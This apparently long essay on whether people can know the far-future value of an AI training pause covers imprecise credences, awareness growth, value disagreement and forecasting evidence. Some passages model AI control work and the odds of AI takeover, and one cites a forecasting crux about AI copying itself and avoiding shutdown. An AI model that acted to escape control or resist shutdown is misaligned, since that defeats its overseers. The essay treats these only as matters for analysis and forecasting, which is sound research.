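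The philosopher Joe Roussos, working with Karim Jebari, compares the risk a measure is meant to reduce with the risks from its side effects. Many existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term prospects, have tiny probabilities, so the side effects can easily matter more. A measure that lowers one risk by one in a million does harm overall if it raises an equally bad risk by two in a million. This version of the argument needs fewer assumptions about outcomes nobody has imagined. It is weaker for AI, because many people on both sides of the pause dispute think the risk is far from tiny. But a year's pause might still change a large risk only slightly.

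### Adding "something else" to the list

Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill think unawareness challenges expected value no more than ordinary uncertainty does. One way to treat the two alike is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "something I have not thought of", to the list of outcomes and give it a probability and a value like any other. DiGiovanni replies that under ordinary uncertainty we can specify the outcomes we are weighing, which we cannot do with a catch-all.

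Suppose a pause is better by 1 unit on average across the outcomes we have thought of. The catch-all, the possibility that we have missed something important, has probability c, and in that case the pause makes an average difference of v units. The total is then (1 − c) + cv. Let v be anything from −10 to 10. If c is 0.05, the total lies between 0.45 and 1.45, so the pause is good whatever v is. If c is 0.5, the total lies between −4.5 and 5.5, so the pause could be good or bad. With this range for v, the sign is certain only when c is below 1/11, or about 9 percent. It is hard to see how anyone could show that the chance of having missed something important is below 9 percent rather than, say, 30 percent.

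Evidence does not easily correct a bad choice of c. Conditionalization requires the probability of the evidence given each hypothesis, and "something I have not thought of" does not imply one. Suppose someone gives two hypotheses about AI development probabilities of 0.50 and 0.41 and leaves 0.09 for the catch-all. An event then occurs that had a probability of 0.1 on the first hypothesis and 0.01 on the second. Because the catch-all does not specify how probable the event was, its new probability could be anywhere from zero, if the event was impossible on it, to 0.62, if the event was certain.

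DiGiovanni disputes the common reply that unknown benefits and unknown harms cancel out because we have no idea which are larger. On this account, the symmetry breaks down when we discover a new consideration. Suppose someone learns of an unexpected way a pause could do harm. That might be a sign of more undiscovered harms, or only a sign that people find harms easier to imagine than benefits. The two readings support opposite conclusions, and it would be a coincidence if they balanced exactly. Buhler makes the same point about Lola. The history of technology suggests that unforeseen harms may outnumber unforeseen benefits, but a bias toward inaction could make people notice reasons against acting more readily than reasons in favor.

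DiGiovanni faced a sharper version of the symmetry argument in *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the Forum in July 2026. A question posted on behalf of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, used Joyce's example of an urn of coins, each with a black side and a grey side. For every coin of bias x, the urn contains one of bias 1 − x. Joyce defends imprecise credences, but he thinks the right credence that a coin drawn from this urn will land grey is exactly one half. The questioner asked why the catch-all should be different, since any reason to treat it as lopsided must already have been thought of, and so can be weighed like any other.

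DiGiovanni replied that people can have general reasons to think the unknown outcomes are asymmetrical without knowing what they are. For example, the considerations that occur to us are probably a biased sample. The questioner accepted this and asked whether the bias could shift the comparison by any amount or only a limited one. This is a good question because a small shift would not change whether the pause is good or bad overall. To defend the empirical premise, DiGiovanni needs the unknown outcomes to be large as well as asymmetrical.

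### When a new possibility comes up

The catch-all also has to change when somebody thinks of something new. Roussos's *Awareness revision and belief extension* (2024) points out that orthodox Bayesianism has no rule for this, because it treats all learning as updating on prior beliefs. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) gives the example of a mathematician who hears of the Riemann hypothesis for the first time, and who may then change methods of proof and beliefs about what is true without learning that anything in particular has happened.

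The best-known proposal, reverse Bayesianism, requires people to keep the ratios between their existing probabilities. Suppose Quinn thinks a pause is twice as likely to help by giving researchers time as to do harm by letting reckless developers catch up. Paula then raises the problem of piled-up work, which he had not thought of. Under reverse Bayesianism, Quinn must keep the ratio at 2 to 1, but he can give the new possibility a probability of 1 percent or 60 percent. Even keeping the ratio may be a mistake, because a burst of work after the pause could also make the extra research time less useful. Roussos reports that the philosopher Anna Mahtani has found counterexamples to the rule, and proposes working out how a person's list of possibilities changes before asking how the probabilities should change.

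In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson ask whether people should keep any opinions that a new idea does not directly affect unchanged, as they do when they conditionalize. In a later talk at Stockholm University, Stefánsson summarized their answer by saying that there are hardly any general rules of rationality for such cases. He argued, however, that surprisingly strict rules govern how people may expect their opinions to change when they foresee becoming aware of more. Both sides of the pause dispute can foresee becoming aware of more, so these rules might limit what each may coherently believe today. But the rules would not make the two sides respond alike when a new idea arrives.

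Wenmackers and Romeijn, whose proposal lets people add hypotheses while they learn, give the catch-all an imprecise credence. Sterkenburg and de Heide say the proposal fails because people could keep adding false hypotheses without end, each made to fit the data already seen. Under their remedy, a new hypothesis gains probability only from observations made after someone proposes it. That seems sensible, but it delays learning about new hypotheses and prevents learning about any that nobody proposes.

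### Which obstacle matters most

A participant in *AMA* asked DiGiovanni which of three things keeps us clueless. The first possibility is that we have not yet developed the theory we need. The second is that nobody could validate such a theory, because we never observe the value of the far future and accuracy about nearer events does not carry over to it. The third is that even a validated theory might not help, because considerations beyond the reach of any theory dominate our impact.

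DiGiovanni thought it was mostly the lack of a theory, but he was open to the other two. He conceded that people could in principle gather enough information about the universe, and reason well enough from it, to stop being clueless without observing the far future itself. Astronomers, for example, have justified opinions about what the Sun will do in five billion years because they have tested their theory of stars on many other stars at different ages.

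DiGiovanni still thinks the standard is very high. One way to meet it would be to test a theory on nearer events, but he sees no reason to expect that accuracy to carry over to the far future with the precision needed, even if AI made people much better at forecasting years ahead. The other would be to argue that the theory captures the relevant considerations in enough detail. He thinks the web of factors is "ludicrously complex", and the theory would have to compress it and also be simple enough to use. Something like the Schrödinger equation would not count because, although it governs the behavior of matter in principle, it is far too hard to solve for a whole civilization.

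DiGiovanni thinks sufficiently advanced AI may or may not overcome these problems. Asked whether cluelessness is increasing or decreasing, he guessed that people are getting slightly better at predicting long-term outcomes, mainly because living through rapid AI progress makes it easier for them to understand what will shape the far future. On his account, the sign is open because of what people know in 2026, and it need not stay open.

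### Whether the two sides share null sets

Merging requires more than a theory that could someday exist. In the pause dispute, the first condition to check is absolute continuity. Liang states the Blackwell–Dubins theorem for people who, after any series of observations, have a definite probability for every future event. Someone who has never thought of an outcome has given it no probability, not even zero. Absolute continuity then neither holds nor fails for that outcome, because one of the probabilities it compares does not exist.

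We could treat an outcome nobody has mentioned to Quinn as one to which he gives probability zero. If Paula has thought of it and considers it possible, her probabilities are not absolutely continuous with respect to his, and she cannot be certain that their opinions will merge. She can help by telling him about it, but neither can tell the other about an outcome that has occurred to neither of them. Nor can they rely on each other's silence as evidence. *Dynamic Awareness* considers restaurants that choose whether to publish their ratings. In the standard analysis, diners take silence as a bad sign, which pushes almost every restaurant to publish. The analysis fails if some diners do not know that the ratings exist.

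Biesel, McSwiggen and colleagues (2025), in *Topological Obstructions to Shared Priors*, study people who consider different sets of possibilities. They call two people compatible if, once both confine themselves to the possibilities they share, they have the same probabilities. They then ask whether a whole group could have started from a single prior. In one of their examples, three people are trying to identify a metal, and each considers only three candidates:

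| | Platinum | Aluminum | Iron | Bismuth | Copper | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | | | |
| Second person | | | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | |
| Third person | 0.3 | | | 0.2 | | 0.5 |

Any two of the three people have exactly one metal in common, so they would become certain of it if they pooled their information. Each pair is therefore compatible, but no single prior could have produced all three opinions. It would have to make iron more probable than platinum to match the first person, bismuth more probable than iron to match the second, and platinum more probable than bismuth to match the third.

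Biesel and colleagues prove that this can happen only if the pattern of overlaps has a hole, as when every two of three people share a possibility but all three share none. If everyone gives positive probability to at least one shared possibility, pairwise compatibility guarantees a common prior for the group, and the whole group would agree after pooling its evidence. Debates about a pause involve many people with different lists of outcomes, so agreement between each pair on the outcomes they have both considered would not show that the whole group interprets evidence in the same way.

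The model fits the metal example better than the pause dispute. There, each person has ruled out some metals by observing something, such as the sample's color, so the others have good reason to rule them out too. But if Quinn has never thought of an outcome, Paula has no reason to drop it. Biesel and colleagues also assume that everyone describes the possibilities in a shared language, and they leave for later work the case of people whose languages are only partly translatable. That case may be closer to the pause dispute, where researchers still argue about what it means for an AI system to be aligned.

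The condition is easy to satisfy for coarse questions. Paula and Quinn can both give some probability to each answer when they ask whether reckless developers would ignore a pause, or whether safety research would speed up. The condition is difficult to satisfy only for the finer possibilities that the far-future sign may depend on.

### Whether any evidence bears on the sign

The world will either have an AI pause or not, so nobody will be able to compare the two histories. Any evidence about whether a pause is good or bad for the far future therefore depends on a theory of what pauses do. Suppose Paula and Quinn agree that a pause could be good in two ways, by giving safety researchers time or by leading to an international agreement. Both start with a probability of 0.5 that it is good. If it is good, Paula thinks research time is four times as likely to be the reason as an agreement,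 while Quinn thinks an agreement is four times as likely.

They then learn that rival developers caught up during the pause. They agree that the probability of this was 0.2 if the pause is good because of research time, 0.8 if it is good because of an agreement, since rivals bargain more seriously as equals, and 0.5 if it is bad. Paula therefore gives the news a probability of 0.32 if the pause is good, and Quinn gives it 0.68. Her probability that the pause is good falls to 0.39, and his rises to 0.58.

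The polling experts' opinions diverged for the same reason, but they were going to find out who won the election. No later observation will show whether the pause was good or bad for the far future. More news could still bring Paula and Quinn together by showing which mechanism was at work, for instance if governments signed an agreement and kept it. They would still have to work out how such an agreement affects the next million years. Evidence can therefore inform individual links between a pause and the far future, but it becomes scarcer as the links get more distant.

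One response is to look at how the unforeseen consequences of similar past decisions turned out. Buhler objects that longtermists have almost no comparable decisions to study. Benjamin Franklin's bequests to Boston and Philadelphia did grow for two centuries, but that shows only that someone can have a lasting effect, not that anyone has predictably made the total outcome better over the very long run.

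### Whether it arrives before the choice

Even relevant evidence can arrive too late, as the last inspection of the container did. Some longtermists hope to avoid this by focusing on lock-in, meaning events in the near future that would fix the course of everything afterwards. If advanced AI causes such an event within ten years, people might see the decisive evidence in their own lifetimes.

DiGiovanni thinks a short timescale helps less than it appears to, because the difficulty of prediction depends on how many unfamiliar paths events could take, and AI could bring a great deal of change within a few years. He compares our position to that of altruists in 1900 trying to foresee events a century away. Lock-in is a further difficulty, because once an event has fixed the course of the future, people can no longer use what they learn from it to choose a different course.

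Much of the evidence about whether developers would comply with a pause in AI training, and what researchers would do with the time, can come only from a pause. People must decide whether to start the first one without that evidence, although they could use it later to decide whether to extend the pause or start another. Waiting for better evidence means continuing training in the meantime, which is one of the two options in dispute.

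### Disagreement about values

In the pause example, both people agreed on what would make a future good. People in real disputes may not, and the sign of an intervention's value can depend on that disagreement. Suppose two people agree that a pause raises the chance of humanity's survival by one percentage point and has no other effect. They also agree that a surviving civilization would contain 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering. Someone who gives the two equal weight values that future at 80 and the pause at 0.8. Someone who thinks a unit of suffering counts ten times as much values the future at −100 and the pause at −1. They agree on every fact, so no observation gives either of them a reason to change their view of the pause.

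Many disagreements mix values with facts. DiGiovanni models work on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems in check even if they have the wrong goals. In one version, this work makes it 2 percentage points less likely that an AI takes over and shapes the future by its own values. It makes a future run by benevolent humans 1 point more likely, one run by malevolent humans 0.1 points more likely, and all other outcomes together 0.9 points more likely. If the AI's future has a value of 0.7, the benevolent one 2, the malevolent one −0.2 and the rest 0, the work raises expected value by 0.0058, but it lowers expected value by 0.0122 if the benevolent future is worth only 0.2.

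Someone might choose 0.2 because of an ethical view about which lives are worth creating, or because they suspect that even well-meaning people would reflect or cooperate less than some AI systems would. Evidence could in principle bear on that suspicion. People also change their ethical views after argument and reflection, but they are not then conditionalizing on observations, and the merging-of-opinions theorems give them no reason to expect to converge.

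### Judgments that seem to have reversed

Pessimists also appeal to history. If people who tried to improve the far future kept discovering that they had the sign wrong, we should expect more such discoveries. DiGiovanni's main AI example is the early effort to publicize the dangers of advanced AI. It seemed clearly good at the time, but it may have drawn attention to the technology and helped create the companies now racing to build it. In Greaves and MacAskill's example, someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the distant future might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without considering the benefits of science.

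The argument assumes only that people's best judgment of the sign of publicity about AI risk changed when they learned of a new consideration, which suggests that their present judgment may change too. It does not require that the publicity did more harm than good, which nobody has established and, on DiGiovanni's own view, nobody could.

In *AMA*, a participant named Ben disputed that the considerations were new. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had coined the term "attention hazard" in 2011, and at a conference in 2015 someone told Ben that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organization, was doing net harm because of this hazard. In his view, then, people who publicized AI risk had misjudged a known risk. Ben also disputed the novelty of another supposed reversal, that persuading people to eat less beef may lead them to eat smaller animals instead, which would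 kill more animals. He thought he had seen that idea in a 2007 post, perhaps before he joined the movement.

DiGiovanni replied that many of these are cases of coarse awareness. People knew in general terms that publicity could backfire, but arguably gave the risk too little weight because they had not pictured the specific ways it could happen.

If both sides have a possibility on their lists but give it the wrong probability, evidence can correct them, and the merging theorems address this kind of error. The theorems do not help when the possibility is missing from the lists. Coarse awareness falls somewhere between these two cases. DiGiovanni's reply could be used to explain almost any misjudged risk, because almost any such risk looks vague in hindsight. The reply is convincing only where people changed their estimate when they saw a specific mechanism described. If they had already described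 the mechanism and thought it improbable, they made an ordinary error of probability.

Ben's broader impression was that discoveries of this kind have become rarer. Conversations at effective altruism conferences seemed to him to be mostly more precise versions of those from 2016. The rate of such discoveries greatly affects how likely today's judgments are to last. If the apparent sign of an action has a 30 percent chance of reversing each decade, today's judgment has only a 53 percent chance of matching the one people will hold in 30 years. If the chance of reversal is 5 percent per decade, the chance of a match is 86 percent.

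Ben acknowledged that people might be bad at this research, or that the next big surprise might not have arrived yet. Another participant thought a few decades were too short a record for judging effects on the far future, and suggested looking back a thousand years. The Chinese alchemists who discovered gunpowder were looking for a way to live forever, and could hardly have given a sensible probability to modern warfare. For the recent cases, at least, dated posts and talks show which risks people had described in advance and how seriously they took them.

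## The view that research can settle part of the AI dispute

Richard Ngo agrees that many of the AI safety movement's actions backfired, but he draws a more hopeful lesson from them than DiGiovanni does. In an exchange with DiGiovanni on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ngo compared the movement to an adolescent organism, which gains a great deal of experience from its encounters with the world. The value of what the movement has done so far may depend mainly on what it learns from that experience. Ngo thinks one lesson it has already learned is that people could have avoided many of the mistakes by relying less on explicit models and more on, for example, cooperative instincts such as honesty.

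DiGiovanni replied that people have reason to trust their instincts about staying alive, because they can see how people who follow them tend to fare. Nobody has seen which instincts improve the far future. He also thought it was not enough to say that the lessons "may well" matter most, since the damage already done might matter more.

### A theory of social change

Ngo also asked whether we would still be clueless about founding something like an AI safety movement if we had a theory of politics and society about as good as twentieth-century economics. DiGiovanni thought we would be, because a movement that succeeds in improving the far future is too unlike the cases anyone could have tested the theory on.

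The question suggests that the pause dispute stays open because of a gap in knowledge that research could fill. In the urn example, the believer and the doubter came to agree because they both knew how probable each color was under each hypothesis. People who disagree about a pause have no such shared likelihoods. They may not even agree on how probable secret training runs would be if a pause were working. A good theory of social change could supply these likelihoods.

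It would also let people treat a pause as one of many similar events. In 1974, molecular biologists stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety rules at a conference the next year. A theory that covered this moratorium, arms control treaties and the ban on commercial whaling could be tested against all of them. The Forum essay *Can Political Theory be a consequentialist response to Cluelessness?* asks whether existing thought about laws and institutions could guide people who accept DiGiovanni's challenge.

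Economics is a sensible standard because it often gives the direction of an effect without its size. Most economists expect that holding rents well below the market level will reduce the supply of rental housing, even if they disagree about how much. Knowing the direction is enough to settle a dispute about whether an effect is positive or negative, but if a pause affects the far future through a series of steps, a theory has to get the direction of their combined effect right.

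Suppose the theory has a 0.9 probability of correctly predicting whether each step raises or lowers the next, and its errors are independent. Its prediction of the overall direction is right whenever the number of errors is even, which for k steps has a probability of (1 + 0.8ᵏ)/2. That is 0.66 for five steps and 0.55 for ten. If the theory is right about each step with a probability of 0.99, the figure for ten steps is 0.91. A real pause would act through many series of steps, so the sizes of their effects would matter too. A theory as good as economics might therefore settle what a pause does over a few steps, and the hopeful view is strongest if a few steps are enough.

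### Whether learning is ever justified

Nobody has such a theory yet, so someone would have to decide to look for it. DiGiovanni's argument applies to that decision too and implies that we have no impartial reason to prefer research to anything else we might do. Several critics find this hard to believe.

In Tremlett's Forum discussion *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), K. Kirdan appeals to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will find many of the same means useful, including knowledge. If people could in principle come to know that some strategies are good, Kirdan asks, why would they never be justified in trying to find out? It seems strange that a strategy aimed at ending cluelessness should be no better justified than acting at random.

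Kirdan admits that the value of learning is less obvious than it first seemed. Learning takes resources, and people with imprecise credences may even pay to avoid free information, as the ticket buyer did in the dilation example. DiGiovanni objects that someone who spends an evening thinking about which interventions are robust might later attempt one that does more harm than whatever they would otherwise have done. Kirdan answers that learning can go wrong in any field, and that nobody has explained why impartial altruism should be a special case.

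The best explanation for why study improves choices in other fields is probably feedback. A medical student who learns something false will sometimes find out when a patient fails to recover. Someone who adopts a false theory of the far future will never see that future, so nothing ensures that further study improves their choices. This weakens the analogy with other fields, though it does not show that study is useless.

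In the same discussion, Vasco Grilo compared killing the 100 people whose work would do most to reduce uncertainty about how to compare actions with giving them $10 million that would otherwise pay for torture. He thought the choice had a justified answer on impartial grounds, though he expected DiGiovanni to disagree. DiGiovanni agreed that we should give them the money, but denied that an impartial comparison of total consequences justifies the choice. The example is a poor test of that claim, because almost everyone has strong reasons besides total consequences to oppose murder and torture. If the alternative were to spend the $10 million on fireworks, preferring research would still seem sensible, but far less obviously so.

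These exchanges were part of a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. The competition drew 76 essays, according to *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett 2026). The three judges, including DiGiovanni, decided not to award a special prize of up to $50,000.

### Simulated agents that explore

The most detailed defense of learning is *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026), a Forum post that uses simulations. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay and code.

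In the first simulation, an agent has 500 turns. On each turn it chooses either one of ten interventions, about half of them harmful, or a safe option worth nothing. It sees a noisy result each time it intervenes. An agent with a precise prior earned about 661 units on average. An agent with imprecise credences that picked at random among the options it could not rule out earned about 670, which is not a meaningful difference. A third agent had the same imprecise credences but kept to the safe option unless an intervention was certain to have a higher expected value. It did not intervene in any of the 300 runs, so it learned nothing and earned nothing.

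DiGiovanni replied that he had never recommended inaction. On his view, impartial altruism gives us no reason to favor doing nothing either, and other kinds of reasons can guide the choice. The simulation is therefore a good argument against treating inaction as a safe default, as some of his readers might, but it doesn't contradict his conclusion.

The second simulation removes the feedback. The agent chooses once between two actions, one good and the other equally bad, with no evidence about which is which. Over 200,000 trials, acting on a precise best guess did no better than flipping a coin. The essay accepts that DiGiovanni is right about choices like this, but argues that real altruists choose policies they can revise as they learn.

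The third simulation compares two such policies. Staying in a familiar field earns 1 unit per turn. An unfamiliar field earns 2 units per turn if it is favorable, but entering it costs 50 units if it is harmful, after which the agent goes back to the familiar field. Over T turns, exploring therefore gains T units in the favorable case and loses 51 in the harmful one, counting the turn spent finding out. If p is the probability that the field is favorable, exploring is better whenever

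p > 51/(T + 51).

With 500 turns, the threshold is about 0.09. An agent whose credence ranges from 0.15 to 0.9 doesn't need to settle on a single probability to know that it should explore, because the whole range is above the threshold.

DiGiovanni objects that we don't know T, the number of turns remaining. At the bottom of that range, exploring is better only if at least 289 turns remain, so an agent who thinks there might be 100 turns or 500 can't tell which policy is better. The result is just as sensitive to the size of the possible harm. If entering a harmful field does 100 units of harm instead of 50, the threshold for 500 turns rises to 0.17, and the agent's range no longer determines which policy is better.

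His other main objection is that the simulated agent learns everything it needs from a single visit. Real inquirers discover some new considerations, but they would need to discover every one that could reverse the sign. The simulation shows that people with imprecise credences can still have good reason to learn. Whether learning about AI is like the third simulation or the second depends on whether people can tell how the far future is going from anything they can observe.

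### Near-term events as proxies

Defenders of the hopeful view can answer by appealing to lock-in. AI systems might take control from humans, humanity might go extinct, or governments might create very long-lasting institutions. If most of AI's influence on the far future comes through near-term events like these, we could learn what a pause did without watching the next million years. We would need to know how it changed the chances of these events and what they mean for the future.

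Medical researchers use the same kind of reasoning when they measure a surrogate outcome, which they can observe early, in place of the outcome that matters. A trial might measure blood pressure because waiting to see who has a stroke would take years. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a perfect surrogate requires. It must help predict the final outcome and capture the treatment's whole effect on that outcome. If blood pressure were a perfect surrogate for stroke, then once we knew a patient's blood pressure, learning which treatment the patient had received would not change our estimate of the chance of a stroke.

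The second requirement is easy to overlook. Heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats. A trial then compared two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took the placebo. Although irregular heartbeats predicted death well, doctors could not tell from the drugs' effect on them whether the drugs would save lives, because the drugs also affected the heart in other ways.

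The same thing could happen with a pause. Suppose AI takeover has a probability of 20 percent without a pause and 15 percent with one. Paula thinks the far future has a 60 percent chance of being good if there is no takeover and a 10 percent chance if there is. If the pause makes no other difference, it raises the chance of a good future from 50 percent to 52.5 percent. But suppose it also allows a less careful government to take the lead, which lowers the chance of a good future without a takeover from 60 to 56 percent. The pause still makes a takeover less likely, but the overall chance of a good future falls to 49.1 percent.

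A proxy fails in a different way when people disagree about what it predicts. Quinn might think that AI systems would cooperate better than humans do, and put the chance of a good future at 50 percent after a takeover and 40 percent without one. The same pause, with no side effects, would then lower the chance of a good future from 42 to 41.5 percent. Evidence that pauses prevent takeovers would make Paula more confident that a pause is good and Quinn more confident that it is bad, so measuring the proxy better would widen their disagreement.

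Medical researchers can settle such a disagreement by collecting trials that measured both the surrogate and the final outcome. Nobody has observed the far future that follows an AI takeover, or the absence of one, so the link between the two has to come from theory and from views about value. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) lists "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes" among the reasons ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to these risks.

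Extinction is the proxy with the clearest link, because a species that has died out has no future, but people still have to judge whether humanity's future would have been good and what might take its place. In Buhler's *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026), a short story about DiGiovanni's argument, passengers who suspend judgment on whether extinction would be bad leave the train before it moves. The others travel through a series of increasingly realistic choices, from not pressing a button that is certain to end humanity, to stopping an AI or a group of bioengineers from trying to kill everyone, to trying to persuade the US government to take nuclear risks more seriously.

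Uncertainty grows along the way because of what Buhler calls the Smokey Bear effect, after the mascot of American campaigns against forest fires. Putting out small fires can leave a forest more vulnerable to a large one. Likewise, if humanity survived a failed attempt to destroy it, it might become much better at avoiding the next one, so preventing the first attempt could raise the risk of extinction later. The effect hardly matters if the attempt would almost certainly have succeeded, but matters more if most people would probably have survived.

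Buhler argues that if we are justified in stopping the AI, cluelessness must begin somewhere further along the line of cases, and DiGiovanni has to explain why it always begins before the choices people actually face. One reader objected that the early cases are easy only because their descriptions include the long-term result. That is true of the button, but less true of the AI that is trying to kill everyone, since it might fail. Buhler does not claim to have found a realistic choice that comes before cluelessness begins, but the story turns a general argument about cluelessness into a question about particular cases, and research could make some of them clearer. For instance, historians could study whether societies that came close to disaster became safer afterwards.

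### What forecasting records show

After DiGiovanni objected to the simulations, dan.pandori asked him what he could see tomorrow that would convince him that people can know the long-term consequences of their actions. dan.pandori thought that bad short- and medium-term forecasts would be a reason to take cluelessness more seriously, so good ones should be a reason to take it less seriously.

For anyone with precise probabilities, if one result would raise a probability, the opposite result must lower it, because the present probability is the average of the possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is. But the two changes need not be the same size. Suppose someone gives cluelessness a probability of 0.5 and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that near-term forecasts will turn out worthless, which would raise the probability of cluelessness to 0.9. If the forecasts turn out well,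 that probability falls only to about 0.46.

The largest body of evidence comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, describes how 169 people spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. Some were experts on these threats and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-range questions. They went through four stages of discussion, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Large disagreements about the main risks remained at the end.

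The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* analyzes the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by September 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent probability to this happening by then, and experts 8.6 percent. Across four questions on AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

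These results favor the experts' picture of AI progress. Based on the Olympiad question alone, someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right about AI should now favor the experts by about 3.7 to 1. But the experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical member of either group did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, but the median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

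The most important finding for the hopeful view is that forecasters' short-range accuracy had close to zero correlation with their opinions about the risks by 2100. None of the correlations the institute found were statistically significant. If the best forecasters had tended to share a view of those risks, everyone else would have had some reason to adopt it. Three years of questions, many of them about rare events that did not happen, may be too few to reveal a link. More questions will be resolved in 2030. Until then, the record helps us choose between views of AI progress but not between estimates of existential risk.

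Few forecasting records cover longer periods. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not which borders would change. So on some subjects, expertise can improve forecasts even decades ahead. But both subjects change slowly, which makes them easier to forecast than a technology that may change quickly, and 25 years is very short compared with the far future.

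### Eight weeks of argument

The tournament did not settle whether people would agree if they studied each other's arguments more closely. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the institute's attempt to find out, which brought together 22 people in April and May 2023. Eleven of them, nine superforecasters and two experts, were skeptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The other eleven were experts who were concerned about this risk, recommended by staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks the participants read, wrote forecasts and talked by video. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

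At the start, the median skeptic gave the catastrophe a probability of 0.10 percent and the median concerned participant gave it 25 percent. By the end, the medians were 0.12 percent and 20 percent. The concerned group's median odds fell from about 333 times the skeptics' to about 208 times. The arguments may explain little of this small narrowing, because many participants said that something else had changed their forecasts, and groups chosen for their extreme opinions often look a little less extreme when measured again.

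Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. The groups disagreed about how to interpret the same facts. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

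The participants also looked for cruxes, questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected one of the top cruxes to close about 5 percent of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for a typical pair of participants. If every crux closed 5 percent of the remaining gap, halving it would take 14 cruxes, and probably more in practice because real cruxes overlap. The concerned group found questions about progress in alignment research most informative, while the skeptics favored questions about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power.

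The institute points out that a single question is unlikely to close a large gap, because people who could find such a question would probably disagree less already. One question both groups found highly informative was whether their own peers would change their minds. That may be reasonable, since peers notice evidence that others miss, but it also means that a group could keep its members from changing their minds.

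The groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The median skeptic put the probability at 30 percent, and the median concerned participant put it at 40 percent. They mainly disagreed about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Two people with those dates could agree about the long-run danger and still disagree about the value of a pause now.

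Twenty-two people are too few to support a general rule, but researchers who have worked with opponents on other subjects report similar experiences. In the survey *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent said that beliefs had changed, 24 percent said they had not, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Many thought they had learned when each side's theory applied, a kind of progress that a single probability does not measure.

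### A panel that follows the news

Much more evidence about AI has appeared since 2023. The institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and superforecasters, so it can track how their opinions change as they all receive the same news. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which reports the first results, found that disagreement between experts made up about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other half. For example, if each expert's forecast of a date had a standard deviation of ten years, the experts' central estimates would also have a standard deviation of about ten years.

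In the summer of 2025 and in April and May 2026, the panel rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute's report on the second survey, compares the average answers from the two surveys. The table shows these averages alongside the results of the adversarial collaboration.

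| Question | Groups | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Concerned and skeptical | 25% and 0.10% | 20% and 0.12% |
| AI's importance by 2040 | Experts and superforecasters | 7.86 and 7.50 | 8.06 and 7.89 |
| AI's importance by 2040 | Experts and the public | 7.86 and 7.18 | 8.06 and 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half in nine months, from 0.36 levels to 0.17, because the superforecasters moved further in the same direction. We would expect this on the optimistic view of learning when people follow the same relevant events. The gap between experts and the public grew slightly, perhaps because the public paid less attention to the same news or interpreted it differently. These figures are averages, so they do not show whether individuals within each group came closer together.

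The panel also came closer than the other studies to asking whether AI's effects would be good. In the second survey, 57.5 percent of experts, 69.8 percent of superforecasters and 42.0 percent of the public expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The experts and superforecasters nearly agreed on how important AI would be, but they differed by 12 percentage points on whether it would be beneficial. The question covers only one country and two decades, and an answer to it does not imply any view about a pause. A person who expects AI to do a great deal of good might oppose a pause to avoid delaying the benefits, or support one to protect them.

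### Agreement on dates and disagreement about a pause

Forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability are easier to correct than forecasts of its effects, because new evidence arrives every few months. The AI Futures Project has published its forecasts often enough for us to follow these corrections. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described AI progress in enough detail to be checked. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace they had predicted. They later revised that estimate to about 75 percent.

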